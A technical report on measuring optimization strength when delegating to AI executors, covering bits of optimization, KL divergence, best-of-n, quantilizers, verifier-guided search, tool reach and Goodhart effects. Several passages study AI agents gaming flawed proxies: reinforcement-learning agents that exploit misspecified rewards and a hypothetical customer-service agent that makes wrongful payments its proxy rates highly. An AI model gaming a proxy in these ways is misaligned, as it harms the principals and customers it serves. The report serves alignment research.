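More bits of optimization may not produce a noticeably better result. *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum discussion from 2012, considers a problem where every solution has a value between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. One participant replied that this is a fact about the problem, which leaves little room for improvement. That seems right, but it means a modeller must know how the values are distributed to infer gains or losses from the number of bits.

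An optimizer can also have enormous effects while achieving few bits of optimization. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads. The AI can never achieve much more than 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a giant structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone.

Other critics wanted the measure to reflect difficulty. One compared two tasks that each require an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may be the same, so only two outputs are correct and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. In the second, the output must play as a pleasant song. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task, while the second takes skill. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only because people see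 the pattern at once. It would be harder than the second for someone who could only try random outputs and learn whether each one passed. He thinks human impressions of difficulty belong in a separate concept built on top of the measure.

A count of bits also leaves out how much time and computing power the search used. A critic in the 2012 discussion complained that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the maximum score despite being "brain-dead". The reply was that the score applies to a whole system in its actual circumstances, so an AI that somebody will switch off in a year gets nothing for a search that needs a century. This answer works for a model of delegation, where the modeller usually wants to know what an executor will do, not how cleverly it does it. But the modeller then has to state the time and computing power along with the bits.

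Bits also fail to separate how well an executor searches from which outcomes it can reach. In another commenter's example, a village idiot learns the password to a huge abandoned bank account and can then achieve more than Einstein. The idiot's bits go up if they are counted over everything that might happen in the world. To separate the two, a modeller has to calculate the share only over outcomes available to that executor, and recalculate it whenever the executor gets a new password or tool.

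The most serious practical difficulty is knowing the executor's ranking. Any string of thirty coin flips looks highly optimized if we suppose that someone wanted exactly that string. Choosing whichever possible goal gives the most bits doesn't help, because, as a participant in the 2012 discussion noted, everything would then seem to have the goal of obeying the laws of physics and to achieve it perfectly. Yudkowsky proposes using some of the evidence to infer what the agent wants and how capable it is, then checking whether this predicts the rest of the evidence better than a description without goals. The problem largely disappears for an AI executor that selects candidates with a separate scoring model, since the scoring model supplies the ranking. It remains for a human manager, or for a model whose goals emerged in training.

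A single outcome may also be lucky. One commenter described a puzzle with eight positions, six of them equally bad, one better and one solved. A machine that always solves it scores 3 bits. A machine that sometimes stops at the second-best position scores 2 bits when it does, so one run is weak evidence of its ability. The commenter suggested averaging the bits over many runs. Adding them instead would give the first machine 6 bits for solving two puzzles and make it look twice as powerful. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* likewise defines the bits of an action as the average over the outcomes it might produce.

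### Versions that use utilities

The ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. Coming second out of three seems more impressive when second place is nearly as good as first than when it is barely better than last, but the number of bits is the same in both cases. This has led to attempts to include utilities, which are numbers assigned to outcomes to measure these differences.

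John Wentworth's version gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. An agent that maximizes expected utility then also minimizes the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome with a code designed for that distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why this doesn't yield a measure of strength. The extra bits that one action achieves over another equal its extra expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits. Measuring every outcome against the worst one fails too, as described earlier. The essay doesn't find a satisfactory replacement, and a modeller who needs the size of the gain is probably better off reporting it separately.

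### One act in several units

Best-of-16 has a divergence of ln 16 − 15/16, which is 1.84 nats or 2.65 bits. People who count sixteen samples as four doublings call it 4 bits of selection. Yudkowsky's measure gives a third number, which depends on how rare the winning sample turns out to be.

To find its average, take the base policy as the default and assume there are no ties. The share of outcomes at least as good as a single random draw is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its negative natural logarithm follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 nat. The winner of n draws is the rarest of them, so its rarity is the largest of n such exponential values, and the average of that maximum is the harmonic number

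1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

For n = 16, this is 3.38 nats or 4.88 bits.

| n | KL in bits | log₂ n | Average rarity of the winner in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 2 | 3.01 |
| 16 | 2.65 | 4 | 4.88 |
| 100 | 5.22 | 6.64 | 7.48 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 9.97 | 10.80 |

The first row shows a flaw in the raw measure: a single unselected draw already averages 1.44 bits. Half of all such draws land in the top half, a quarter in the top quarter and so on, and the measure credits every one of these as an achievement. A modeller who wants strength to be zero without optimization can subtract 1.44 bits, which leaves 3.43 for best-of-16. (Ties reduce the starting figure. For the worker with three options, it is 0.57.)

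For large n, the columns differ by nearly constant amounts. KL is about 1.44 bits below log₂ n, and the winner's average rarity is about 0.83 bits above it. This makes it easy to convert between them if the executor uses best-of-n and the scores have no ties. Two people can therefore describe the same executor as having 2.65 and 4.88 bits of optimization without disagreeing about anything it does.

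Divergence and bits of rarity combine differently when several layers optimize. If a manager and a worker each use best-of-10, their divergences add up to 2.81 nats, the same as a single best-of-44. Bits of rarity add up across separate tasks if success means doing at least as well on each task, but generally not when one score covers both. Suppose the manager's and worker's choices contribute independent Gaussian amounts with equal variance to the final score, and each lands 2 standard deviations above average. The two results have 5.5 bits of rarity each, or 10.9 in total. The combined score has only 8.7 bits, because many outcomes with a better result from one and a worse result from the other are just as good overall.

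### Quantilizers and tilted policies

An executor can choose at random among the options in the top 1/n of its base policy, in proportion to their base probabilities, instead of keeping the best of its samples. AI safety researchers call such an agent a quantilizer. Its divergence from the base policy is exactly ln n when the cut-off leaves options whose base probabilities sum to exactly 1/n, because it makes each of those options n times as likely and rules out the rest.

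A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/n of the base policy's outputs can work by drawing candidates until one passes the cut-off, which takes n draws on average. Beirami and colleagues compare this procedure with best-of-n by win rate, the chance that the executor's choice scores higher than a fresh draw from the base policy, with ties counting as half. Best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest and the executor has n of them. The quantilizer's win rate is 1 − 1/(2n).

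The table compares four policies on Gaussian scores, including the exponentially tilted policy, which gains the most expected score for a given divergence.

| Policy | KL in nats | Average rarity in bits | Gain in standard deviations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 4.88 | 1.77 | 94% |
| Tilted policy with the same KL | 1.84 | 5.80 | 1.92 | 91% |
| Random pick from the top 16% | 1.84 | 4.09 | 1.52 | 92% |
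| Random pick from the top 1/16 | 2.77 | 5.44 | 1.97 | 97% |

At equal divergence, the tilted policy gains the most score and the quantilizer the least. The tilted policy wins less often than best-of-16, however, and is less consistent, sometimes reaching very high scores and sometimes producing something ordinary. For roughly the same number of draws, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1/16 gains more than best-of-16. This agrees with the finding of Beirami and colleagues that best-of-n makes better use of divergence, while the quantilizer's cut-off method makes better use of computing power.

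These are proxy scores, and policies with similar KL divergences and proxy scores can have very different true scores for the principal. With the worker's invented scores, best-of-6 has a divergence of 0.75 nats, an expected proxy score of 4.88 and an expected true score of 2.71. The tilted policy at β = 1 has a divergence of 0.69 nats, an expected proxy score of 4.91 and an expected true score of 2.31. It surveys only thankful customers on 16 per cent of days, compared with 6 per cent for best-of-6. Tilting gives extra probability to an option with an inflated score because it depends on how far that score exceeds the others, whereas best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank.

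Best-of-n and quantilizers also cannot make any option more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, a safeguard that a KL budget lacks. If the base policy does something disastrous once in 22,000 attempts, best-of-16 does it at most 16 times in 22,000, or 0.07 per cent of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence of 1.84 nats could do it about 24 per cent of the time. Sample counts therefore give a tighter limit on rare disasters than KL does, provided the executor has no other way to optimize. The limit doesn't help if the disaster is already common, and it gives no information about useful actions that no realistic number of samples would contain.

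### When more samples stop helping

Extra samples never hurt if the proxy is perfect. When it is imperfect, they make the executor more likely to find a good candidate, but also more likely to find one whose score is wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) works out how these effects combine.

They measure the proxy's error ε as the square root of its average squared difference from the true score, with the average taken over the base policy's answers. They then compare best-of-n with some good policy that the developer would like to match. The coverage coefficient C, the same sum that appears in the chi-squared formula, indicates how far that policy is from the base policy. With the true score on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, best-of-n falls short of the good policy by at most about

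C/n + ε√n

The first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain something as good as what the target policy would produce. The second grows because best-of-n can make an inaccurately scored answer up to n times as likely. This can multiply the average squared error by n, and so the error by √n.

With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the expression equals 0.67 at 16 samples, falls to a minimum of 0.19 at about 160, and rises to 0.41 at 1,600. The best n is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the proxy's error raises it by a factor of only about 1.6. For a chain, this gives a rough estimate of how much more an executor can usefully search as its reading improves. If its search grows much faster than its reading improves, more search will eventually stop helping.

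These are worst-case guarantees, and a particular executor may do much better. But Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the true score falls behind in proportion to ε√n. They show that even with the best choice of n, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves order ε for a fixed C. With an error of 0.01, these shortfalls are about 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

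They attribute the weakness to n controlling both how thoroughly the executor searches and how much it trusts its proxy. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses a separate setting to control that trust. It draws n candidates as before but chooses among them at random, with probabilities that rise linearly with the score above a cut-off. This is the policy that a chi-squared penalty produces. For a fixed setting, its guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows, and with the right setting it achieves the best possible order of error.

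A year later, Adam Block, who co-wrote the earlier paper, partly disputed its conclusion in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). He and Sriraman argue that the average true score is often the wrong thing to measure. Developers commonly train scoring models on human comparisons between pairs of answers, which record which answer is better but not by how much. Sriraman and Block therefore judge a method by its true win rate, and the proxy by how often it disagrees with the true ranking of two answers from the base policy.

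By these standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier result depended on rare answers with very high true scores, and missing those hardly affects a win rate. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than their own method on win rate. They note that in the 2025 experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the more complicated method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed.

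According to both papers, too large an n does harm. Sriraman and Block's remedy is a quantilizer, which draws N candidates and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them. Increasing N only makes the cut-off more accurate, while M controls how hard the executor optimizes. Sriraman and Block still expect developers to prefer ordinary best-of-n where a falling score at high n isn't a concern.

The disagreement is mostly over what the principal cares about. The win rate is adequate for an owner who wants replies that customers usually prefer, but not for one who fears that one reply in a thousand will leak a customer's data, because it counts a disastrous reply and a slightly disappointing one as one loss each. In a model meant to show when delegation becomes harmful, the average true score is the safer choice, so the less favourable result for best-of-n applies.

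A high win rate on the proxy also does not show that the executor is doing well on the true objective. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that best-of-n can win n/(n + 1) of comparisons, as scored by the proxy, while its true shortfall grows with √n. With 16 samples, the executor appears to beat its base policy 94 per cent of the time, however poor the proxy is.

The best n also varies between requests. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) argues that it depends on how many candidates score close to the maximum. If very few do, aggressive selection is worthwhile, because a cautious method would rarely pick them. If many do, the top scores differ little, and picking the highest mainly selects for errors. (The paper calls this second case heavy-tailed, a different sense from the heavy-tailed errors in work on Goodhart's law.) Its method estimates the pattern from each batch's scores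 and moves between a KL penalty and a chi-squared penalty accordingly. The scores collected for 500 prompts covered the whole range between the two cases, so a single n for every task would be too high for some and too low for others. The estimate can be unreliable with fewer than about 50 samples, so it is hardest to judge how far to trust the proxy when the executor has made only a few attempts.

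## Search breadth and the range of available actions

Some executors draw complete candidates and judge each one only after finishing it. Others build a plan step by step and drop weak beginnings along the way. Search breadth is the number of alternatives an executor of the second kind considers at each step. It is a convenient but incomplete measure of strength. A developer can usually read it from the settings, but two executors with the same breadth can differ greatly in how strongly they select, and breadth doesn't show which actions are available to them.

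### Beams and branches

In beam search, the executor extends each partial plan it holds with several possible next steps, scores the extended plans with its proxy and keeps only the best few. The beam width is the number of plans it keeps, and the branching factor is the number of next steps it tries for each. If both equal b, the full tree contains up to b^t complete sequences after t steps, but the executor keeps only b plans at each step. For b = 4 and t = 5, it keeps 4 plans at each step, while the full tree contains up to 1,024 complete sequences.

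In a hypothetical example, each step adds an independent Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the proxy score, and the executor sees this amount immediately.

| Search | Steps written | Expected gain in score | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 complete plans | 20 | 2.3 | 0.64 |
| Best of 4 options at each step | 20 | 5.1 | 3.18 |
| Best of all 1,024 sequences in one tree | 1,364 | 6.5 | 4.2 to 6.9 |
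| Best of 1,024 separate plans | 5,120 | 7.3 | 5.93 |

The first two searches both have a breadth of 4 and generate twenty steps, but choosing at each step gains more than twice as much as choosing among complete plans. This is because the executor can combine a good first step with a good second one, while a complete plan that starts well may end badly. An executor would have to draw about 57 complete plans to match the gain from choosing at each step. A beam of width 4 generates 68 steps, and its gain falls between those in the second and third rows. The tree does slightly worse than 1,024 separate plans because many of its sequences share their early steps.

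The advantage of choosing at each step, rather than among complete plans, grows with the length of the plan. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) compares the work each method needs to reproduce a target policy. Suppose the target never makes any step more than twice as likely as the base policy does. Over twenty steps, a perfectly guided stepwise search needs roughly 40 draws, ignoring logarithmic factors, while sampling complete plans can take over a million. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for scores that add up across steps. The difference arises because real executors have only n draws; an executor that could sample the exponentially tilted policy exactly would get the same score for the same divergence either way.

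*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives upper limits on KL divergence for a model that chooses among several continuations after every block of 16 tokens. With about fifteen selections per answer, the limit is 2.9 nats for two candidates per block and 27.7 nats for sixteen. Choosing once among sixteen complete answers has a limit of 1.84 nats, and raising that limit to 27.7 would take about three trillion answers. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which describes the block-by-block method, reports that it earns similar rewards to choosing among complete answers, with far fewer candidates.

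How often an executor selects matters as much as how many options it considers. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) describes beam search with a fixed pool of N candidates. A beam of width N with one continuation per plan is best-of-N, while a beam of width 1 is greedy search, which commits to the best-looking step every time. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) moves between beam search and best-of-N by changing only the number of steps between checks.

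### Judging unfinished plans

Real executors rarely know the value of a step when they take it. For language models, developers often train a second model, called a process verifier or process reward model, to score partial answers. These scores are only a proxy for a step's value, and tend to be least reliable early in an answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) reports a correlation between a verifier's score and the correctness of the final answer of about 0.5 when the answer was nearly complete, and about 0.37 ten steps before the end.

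An early mistake is also hard to undo, because the executor has already discarded the better plans. Joo and Klabjan show that these risks compound across steps. If a greedy search has a 2 per cent chance of discarding every workable plan at each step, it fails 45 per cent of the time over thirty steps, by the same formula as the constant loss per hop. A wider beam helps because the search then fails only if several bad plans outscore all the good ones at once. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which the verifier overrates one harmless option by a factor of 1 + ε at every step. Over H steps, the resulting policy drifts from the intended one in proportion to ε√H, so a 10 per cent error matters a great deal after a hundred steps. They address this by letting the executor sometimes erase a step and try again.

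Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose a formula for how many candidates are worth scoring. They imagine one correct candidate among n, better than the others by a quality gap Δ, and a verifier whose scores contain independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from the noise. Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest useful pool:

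n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The largest useful pool is about 8 candidates if the gap is twice the noise and about 91 if it is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the verifier allows a much wider search.

The formula assumes only one correct candidate, however large the pool grows. If a fixed share of candidates is correct instead, a larger pool always helps in a single selection with this kind of noise, because a higher score always makes a candidate more likely to be correct, as in the benign form of Goodhart's law. A lasting fall in accuracy requires a different kind of error, such as a verifier that consistently overrates one type of wrong answer. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds this pattern in a simplified mathematical model. More samples reliably help if the scorer is close enough to the truth, but if it is badly misspecified, results are best at a finite number of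 samples.

### Experiments with wider searches

Dalal and colleagues tested three language models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. They compared a trained process verifier with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts its own text. With a beam width of k, each plan had k continuations, so the executor scored k² candidates at a time. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

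| Model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen | Verifier | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama | Verifier | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral | Verifier | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

When the search used perplexity to score paths, widening it did not help one model and harmed the other two. In one biology question, the search dropped the correct path for a wrong one that scored 0.009 higher. When the search used the verifier instead, all three models did best at the greatest width tested, and Mistral's dip at width 3 is within the margin of error. Dalal and colleagues expect accuracy to fall eventually as the beam widens, but they did not test widths above 4 because a single run on one subject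 at that width took about a week on one graphics processor.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested wider searches, with up to 32 parallel plans and eight continuations for each. They compared beam search with drawing the same number of complete answers, and measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished answer was correct. On a set of school-level problems, beam search with a process verifier was more than 20 percentage points ahead with one plan, but it was behind with 16 and about 5 points behind with 32. On harder competition problems, it was nearly 30 points behind with 32 plans. Coverage under beam search mostly kept rising as plans were added, but more slowly than when drawing complete answers. When they kept eight plans and increased the number of continuations, coverage stopped improving and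 in some cases fell.

They traced most failures to the verifier. In 77 to 89 per cent of failed searches with a verifier trained on final answers, the executor had found a workable partial plan and then discarded it. Cinquin and colleagues found a similar gap between finding and selecting correct answers on 23 sets of maths problems. At least one of eight complete answers was correct 79.8 per cent of the time, but the answer with the highest final verifier score was correct 72.7 per cent of the time. Beam search did no better, reaching at most 71.9 per cent, although it used more computation. Raising the number of options per step in a greedy search from 6 to 20 changed accuracy from 71.6 to 71.2 per cent, a drop too small to show that more options reduce accuracy.

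The clearest example of accuracy rising and then falling as a learned verifier chooses from more answers comes from training. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes a method that generates n answers to each problem, uses a process verifier to help choose four, and trains the model on those. As n went from 4 to 16, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks rose and then fell. In a version that used the verifier only to choose among correct answers, the decline began later, after n = 12.

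Simpler selection rules can fail more severely. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a model answered 75.56 per cent of competition problems correctly with a single attempt. Sampling 80 answers and choosing the one with the highest average log probability lowered this to 65.83 per cent, although at least one of the 80 was correct for 91.67 per cent of problems. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), agents chose each action by majority vote. On one benchmark, raising the number of candidates per step from 1 to 20 lowered their success rate from 22.6 to 15.1 per cent, probably because differently worded versions of the same action split the vote.

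A wider search need not reduce accuracy. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) reports that accuracy improved most when both the number of candidates and the effort spent checking each one increased. Joo and Klabjan left the verifier unchanged but made the beam search keep plans that differed from one another, so that one mistaken judgement was less likely to affect them all. With 64 candidates, this raised one model's accuracy on a standard maths benchmark from 66.4 to 70.2 per cent.

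There is limited evidence that a wider run-time search against a learned verifier eventually lowers true accuracy. There is stronger evidence that, as the search widens, returns diminish and the gap between the best available answer and the chosen one grows. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) finds the same widening gap when models judge their own answers.

### New actions and the payment system

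All these searches choose among actions the executor might have taken anyway. More samples from the same base policy reach further into its tail, but unlike a new tool or permission, they can't produce an action that the policy never takes.

Suppose an AI agent drafts sixteen replies to each customer and sends the one its proxy scores highest. The worst it can do is send a bad reply, which costs the company perhaps $50. The company then connects the agent to its payment system. The agent still draws sixteen candidates, and its divergence from its new base policy is still at most 1.84 nats, but it can now make payments, which it could not do before however many candidates it drew. If one candidate in 10,000 wrongly pays the customer $10,000, and the proxy ranks that candidate first because it would delight the customer, the agent makes the payment for about 16 customers in 10,000, at an average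 cost of $16 per customer.

Lin and Xu (2025) prove a related result for language models in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*. They start from an earlier theorem that a common form of reinforcement learning can only change the probabilities of answers the starting model might already give, and they show that a tool can add to those answers. Their proof uses a task that requires the m-bit output of a random function. A model that can call the function always gets the output, while a model without it has to guess and succeeds with probability 2^−m.

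For m = 40, a correct guess takes about a trillion attempts on average. This is possible in principle, so the practical boundary between breadth and reach depends on how many samples an executor can draw. Some tools increase both. Lin and Xu point out that a few lines of code can check ten million cases that a model could never write out one by one. A modeller who gives an executor a code interpreter should therefore expect its searches to take less compute and its reach to grow.

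### Accuracy, alignment and reach

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of when to delegate that describes an agent by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its value alignment (how closely its goals match the principal's) and its reach (which actions are available to it). The principal, Alice, is uncertain about all three and must decide whether to let the agent, Bob, choose for her.

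Under universal delegation, Alice would let Bob make any decision. If he shares her values, this requires total trust, meaning that whenever she learns that Bob expects some quantity to be at least t, she must expect it to be at least t too. If his values may differ, the condition is stricter, because Bob must share any preference between acts that Alice would have after learning exactly what he believes and wants. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires nearly perfect alignment.

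Context-specific delegation requires only that Alice expect to do better by delegating, over the decisions likely to arise. Bob may face different decisions from Alice because his reach creates new ones. Alice therefore scores her own choices on the decisions she would face and Bob's choices on the decisions he would face. The score is the average loss from wrong decisions minus the average gain from right ones, so lower is better.

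In one example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens any available box with an average payoff of at least zero. Alice can open three boxes, with average payoffs of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can open the same three and two more, with average payoffs of 2.5 and 5. Alice scores −0.11 and Bob −1.57, so she should delegate even though he is no better at choosing. She would still gain if Bob were mildly misaligned and charged a small enough fee.

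Better information doesn't always make up for misalignment, however. In another example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Alice, deciding alone, would open it and get 2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the wrong values, but he overvalues every payoff by 4 or undervalues it by 3. If Bob decides, Alice's average across the twelve possible cases is about 1.92, slightly less than she would get alone.

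Greater reach can also make things much worse, as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge. An executor that understands its principal perfectly can decline a bad option, so new options are dangerous mainly when an executor misreads the objective, as the payment agent does, or when they lead it into riskier situations.

The framework doesn't include optimization strength. Bob always chooses the act he expects to be best by his own standards, so a model of delegation has to add strength as a fourth factor, alongside beliefs, values and reach. If Bob considered only two of his five boxes, those three factors would stay the same, but he would often choose differently.

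### Varying one ability at a time

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) separately varied four kinds of agent capability: the size of the agent's neural network, the resolution of its actions, the noise in its observations and its training time. They trained agents by reinforcement learning on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments and measured the true score. More capable agents often achieved a higher proxy score and a lower true score.

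Some of the declines were abrupt. In a traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it at the entrance. Stopping it kept the more numerous cars on the highway moving fast but left the controlled car stuck. Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions.

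In this report's terms, network size and training time mainly affect how well an agent searches, observation noise affects its accuracy, and action resolution affects its reach. The experiments therefore show that reversals can come from several sources, not just stronger search.

Later work has studied how to prevent such failures. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows that standard learning agents still exploit flawed rewards. In one task, a switch makes rocks appear valuable although the true score still favours diamonds. The proposed agent predicts how it would behave after learning from a new experience and compares this with how it would behave otherwise. Its true scores were close to those of an agent trained on the true reward, although one task also required an accurate model of how its actions changed the world. The search experiments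 above vary breadth in language models, but nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 design directly with language-model agents.

### Converting breadth into KL or bits

When an executor draws n complete candidates from a fixed base policy, the best-of-n formula gives its KL. If it instead picks the best of b options at each of t steps, its KL is at most t times the best-of-b figure. Beam search that keeps several plans has no equally simple formula, but a general upper limit on KL is t ln b, where b is now the branching factor. With four branches, this limit is 6.9 nats over five steps but 33 nats over the 24 steps that Dalal and colleagues allowed, which is too loose to be much use.

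Bits are easier to estimate for a complicated search. A developer can draw 1,000 complete plans from the base policy without searching and count how many score at least as high on the executor's proxy as the plan the search found. If ten do, the search achieved about 6.6 bits. The method works for any kind of search, but 1,000 samples can't measure much beyond 10 bits.

Breadth needs its own variable when the proxy scores partial plans less accurately than complete ones. Two executors can then have the same KL even though one relied on much less accurate scores, so the modeller should also record how often each executor selects and how far from the end of the plan it does so. A separate variable is also useful when an executor lists every possible move instead of sampling, because KL and bits then depend on a default that the modeller has to invent.

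The range of available actions always needs its own description, because drawing more samples from the base policy cannot produce an action that the policy lacks. The modeller can list the available actions, or at least the worst consequences they could have.

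## How strength turns a small misreading into a loss

Two executors can misread an objective by the same amount on average, yet a hundredfold increase in search may help one executor's principal and hurt the other's. The result depends on how often very large errors occur and whether they fall on good or bad options. A single layer of delegation is enough to show this, and the figures below illustrate it with invented settings.

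### Gaussian error

Suppose the true scores of the base policy's options follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the executor's error is an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance v. Proxy scores then have variance 1 + v, so the best of n samples has an expected proxy score of

mₙ√(1 + v)

where mₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

With Gaussian scores, an option's expected true score is a fixed share of its proxy score. The share is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the proxy, which is 1/(1 + v). This gives

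true gain = mₙ√(1 + v) / (1 + v) = mₙ/√(1 + v)

shortfall = mₙ√(1 + v) − mₙ/√(1 + v) = v × mₙ/√(1 + v)

The shortfall is always v times the true gain, and both keep growing with n, so strength never causes a reversal here. Even if v = 4, so that the error varies far more than the true score, the best of 1,000 samples has an expected true score of 1.45, with a shortfall of 5.80. But an executor with a poor reading needs more samples to reach the same expected true score. With v = 1, it needs about 42 to match what a perfect reader gets from ten.

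Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the Gaussian case to errors that are correlated with the true score. If c is the covariance between them, the same steps give a true gain of mₙ(1 + c)/√(1 + v + 2c). This is negative only when c is below −1, which requires the error to vary more than the true score. In that case, which Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude, the executor would do harm from its second sample onwards. With Gaussian scores, more optimization can therefore help or harm, but the true score can't rise and then fall.

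### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When an executor's error has such a tail, the options it selects score well mostly because of error.

Suppose the winning proxy score is 10 and the error is Gaussian with variance 1. An average option, with a true score of 0, needs an error of 10 to reach that score. An option with a true score of 2 needs an error of only 8, which is about 80 million times as likely. That easily makes up for the rarity of good options, so the winner is probably good. Now suppose the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³ and the winning score is 100. The average option needs an error of 100 and the good one needs 98, which is only 6 per cent more likely, so a high score is hardly any evidence of quality.

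The table compares Gaussian error with a crude version of a heavy tail. In the last column, one option in 1,000 has a positive error so large and so variable in size that it outweighs the true score, and the proxy scores every other option correctly. The executor chooses well only if its batch contains none of these high-error options, so the true gain is 0.999ⁿ × mₙ.

| Samples | True gain, perfect proxy | True gain, Gaussian error (v = 0.25) | Shortfall, Gaussian error | True gain, rare huge errors |
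|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.34 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.24 | 0.56 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.90 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 3.44 | 0.86 | 0.00 |

A developer who tested both proxies with up to 100 samples would prefer the one with rare huge errors. By 10,000 samples, that proxy's whole gain in true score has disappeared. The true score doesn't fall below the base policy's average, because the options with huge errors are no worse than any others.

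El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse this pattern for a true score spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error with a power-law tail, whose density falls as x^−β. As selection tightens, the expected true score rises, then drops sharply and returns to its value without optimization. The proxy and the true score also become negatively correlated among the top options. For an option with true score g that passes a high threshold m, the expected proxy score is m + (m − g)/(β − 2). This is higher when g is lower, because a worse option needs a bigger error to pass, and power-law errors that exceed a high threshold tend to exceed it by a wide margin.

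They suggest a limit on selection for such cases. If the proxy and the true score have an overall correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14 per cent of options may be counterproductive. To keep only the top 1 per cent safely, the correlation needs to be about 0.99995.

When the true score also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. If the true score's tail is heavier, the proxy becomes almost perfectly informative among the options it scores highest. If the error's tail is heavier, optimization eventually does harm, though possibly only when it is very strong. In one example, the harm begins only when the executor selects about one option in 4 million, which is far more selective than most tests would cover.

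### Why a KL limit may not help

A KL budget limits the gain in a thin-tailed proxy score to a multiple of the budget's square root. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a heavy-tailed proxy score has no such limit. For any budget, however small, and any target, some policy within the budget has an expected proxy score above the target.

The construction raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the expected score. The KL divergence from the base policy is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/q), where q is the base policy's chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10 and q = 1/t³. Its last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, which equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared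 divergence.

| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | KL in nats | Rényi divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 16.1 |

In the last row, the executor behaves normally 99.99 per cent of the time, yet its expected proxy score still rises by at least 10. If the true score has thin tails, its expected value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which is slightly misleading because the principal gets about what the base policy would have delivered.

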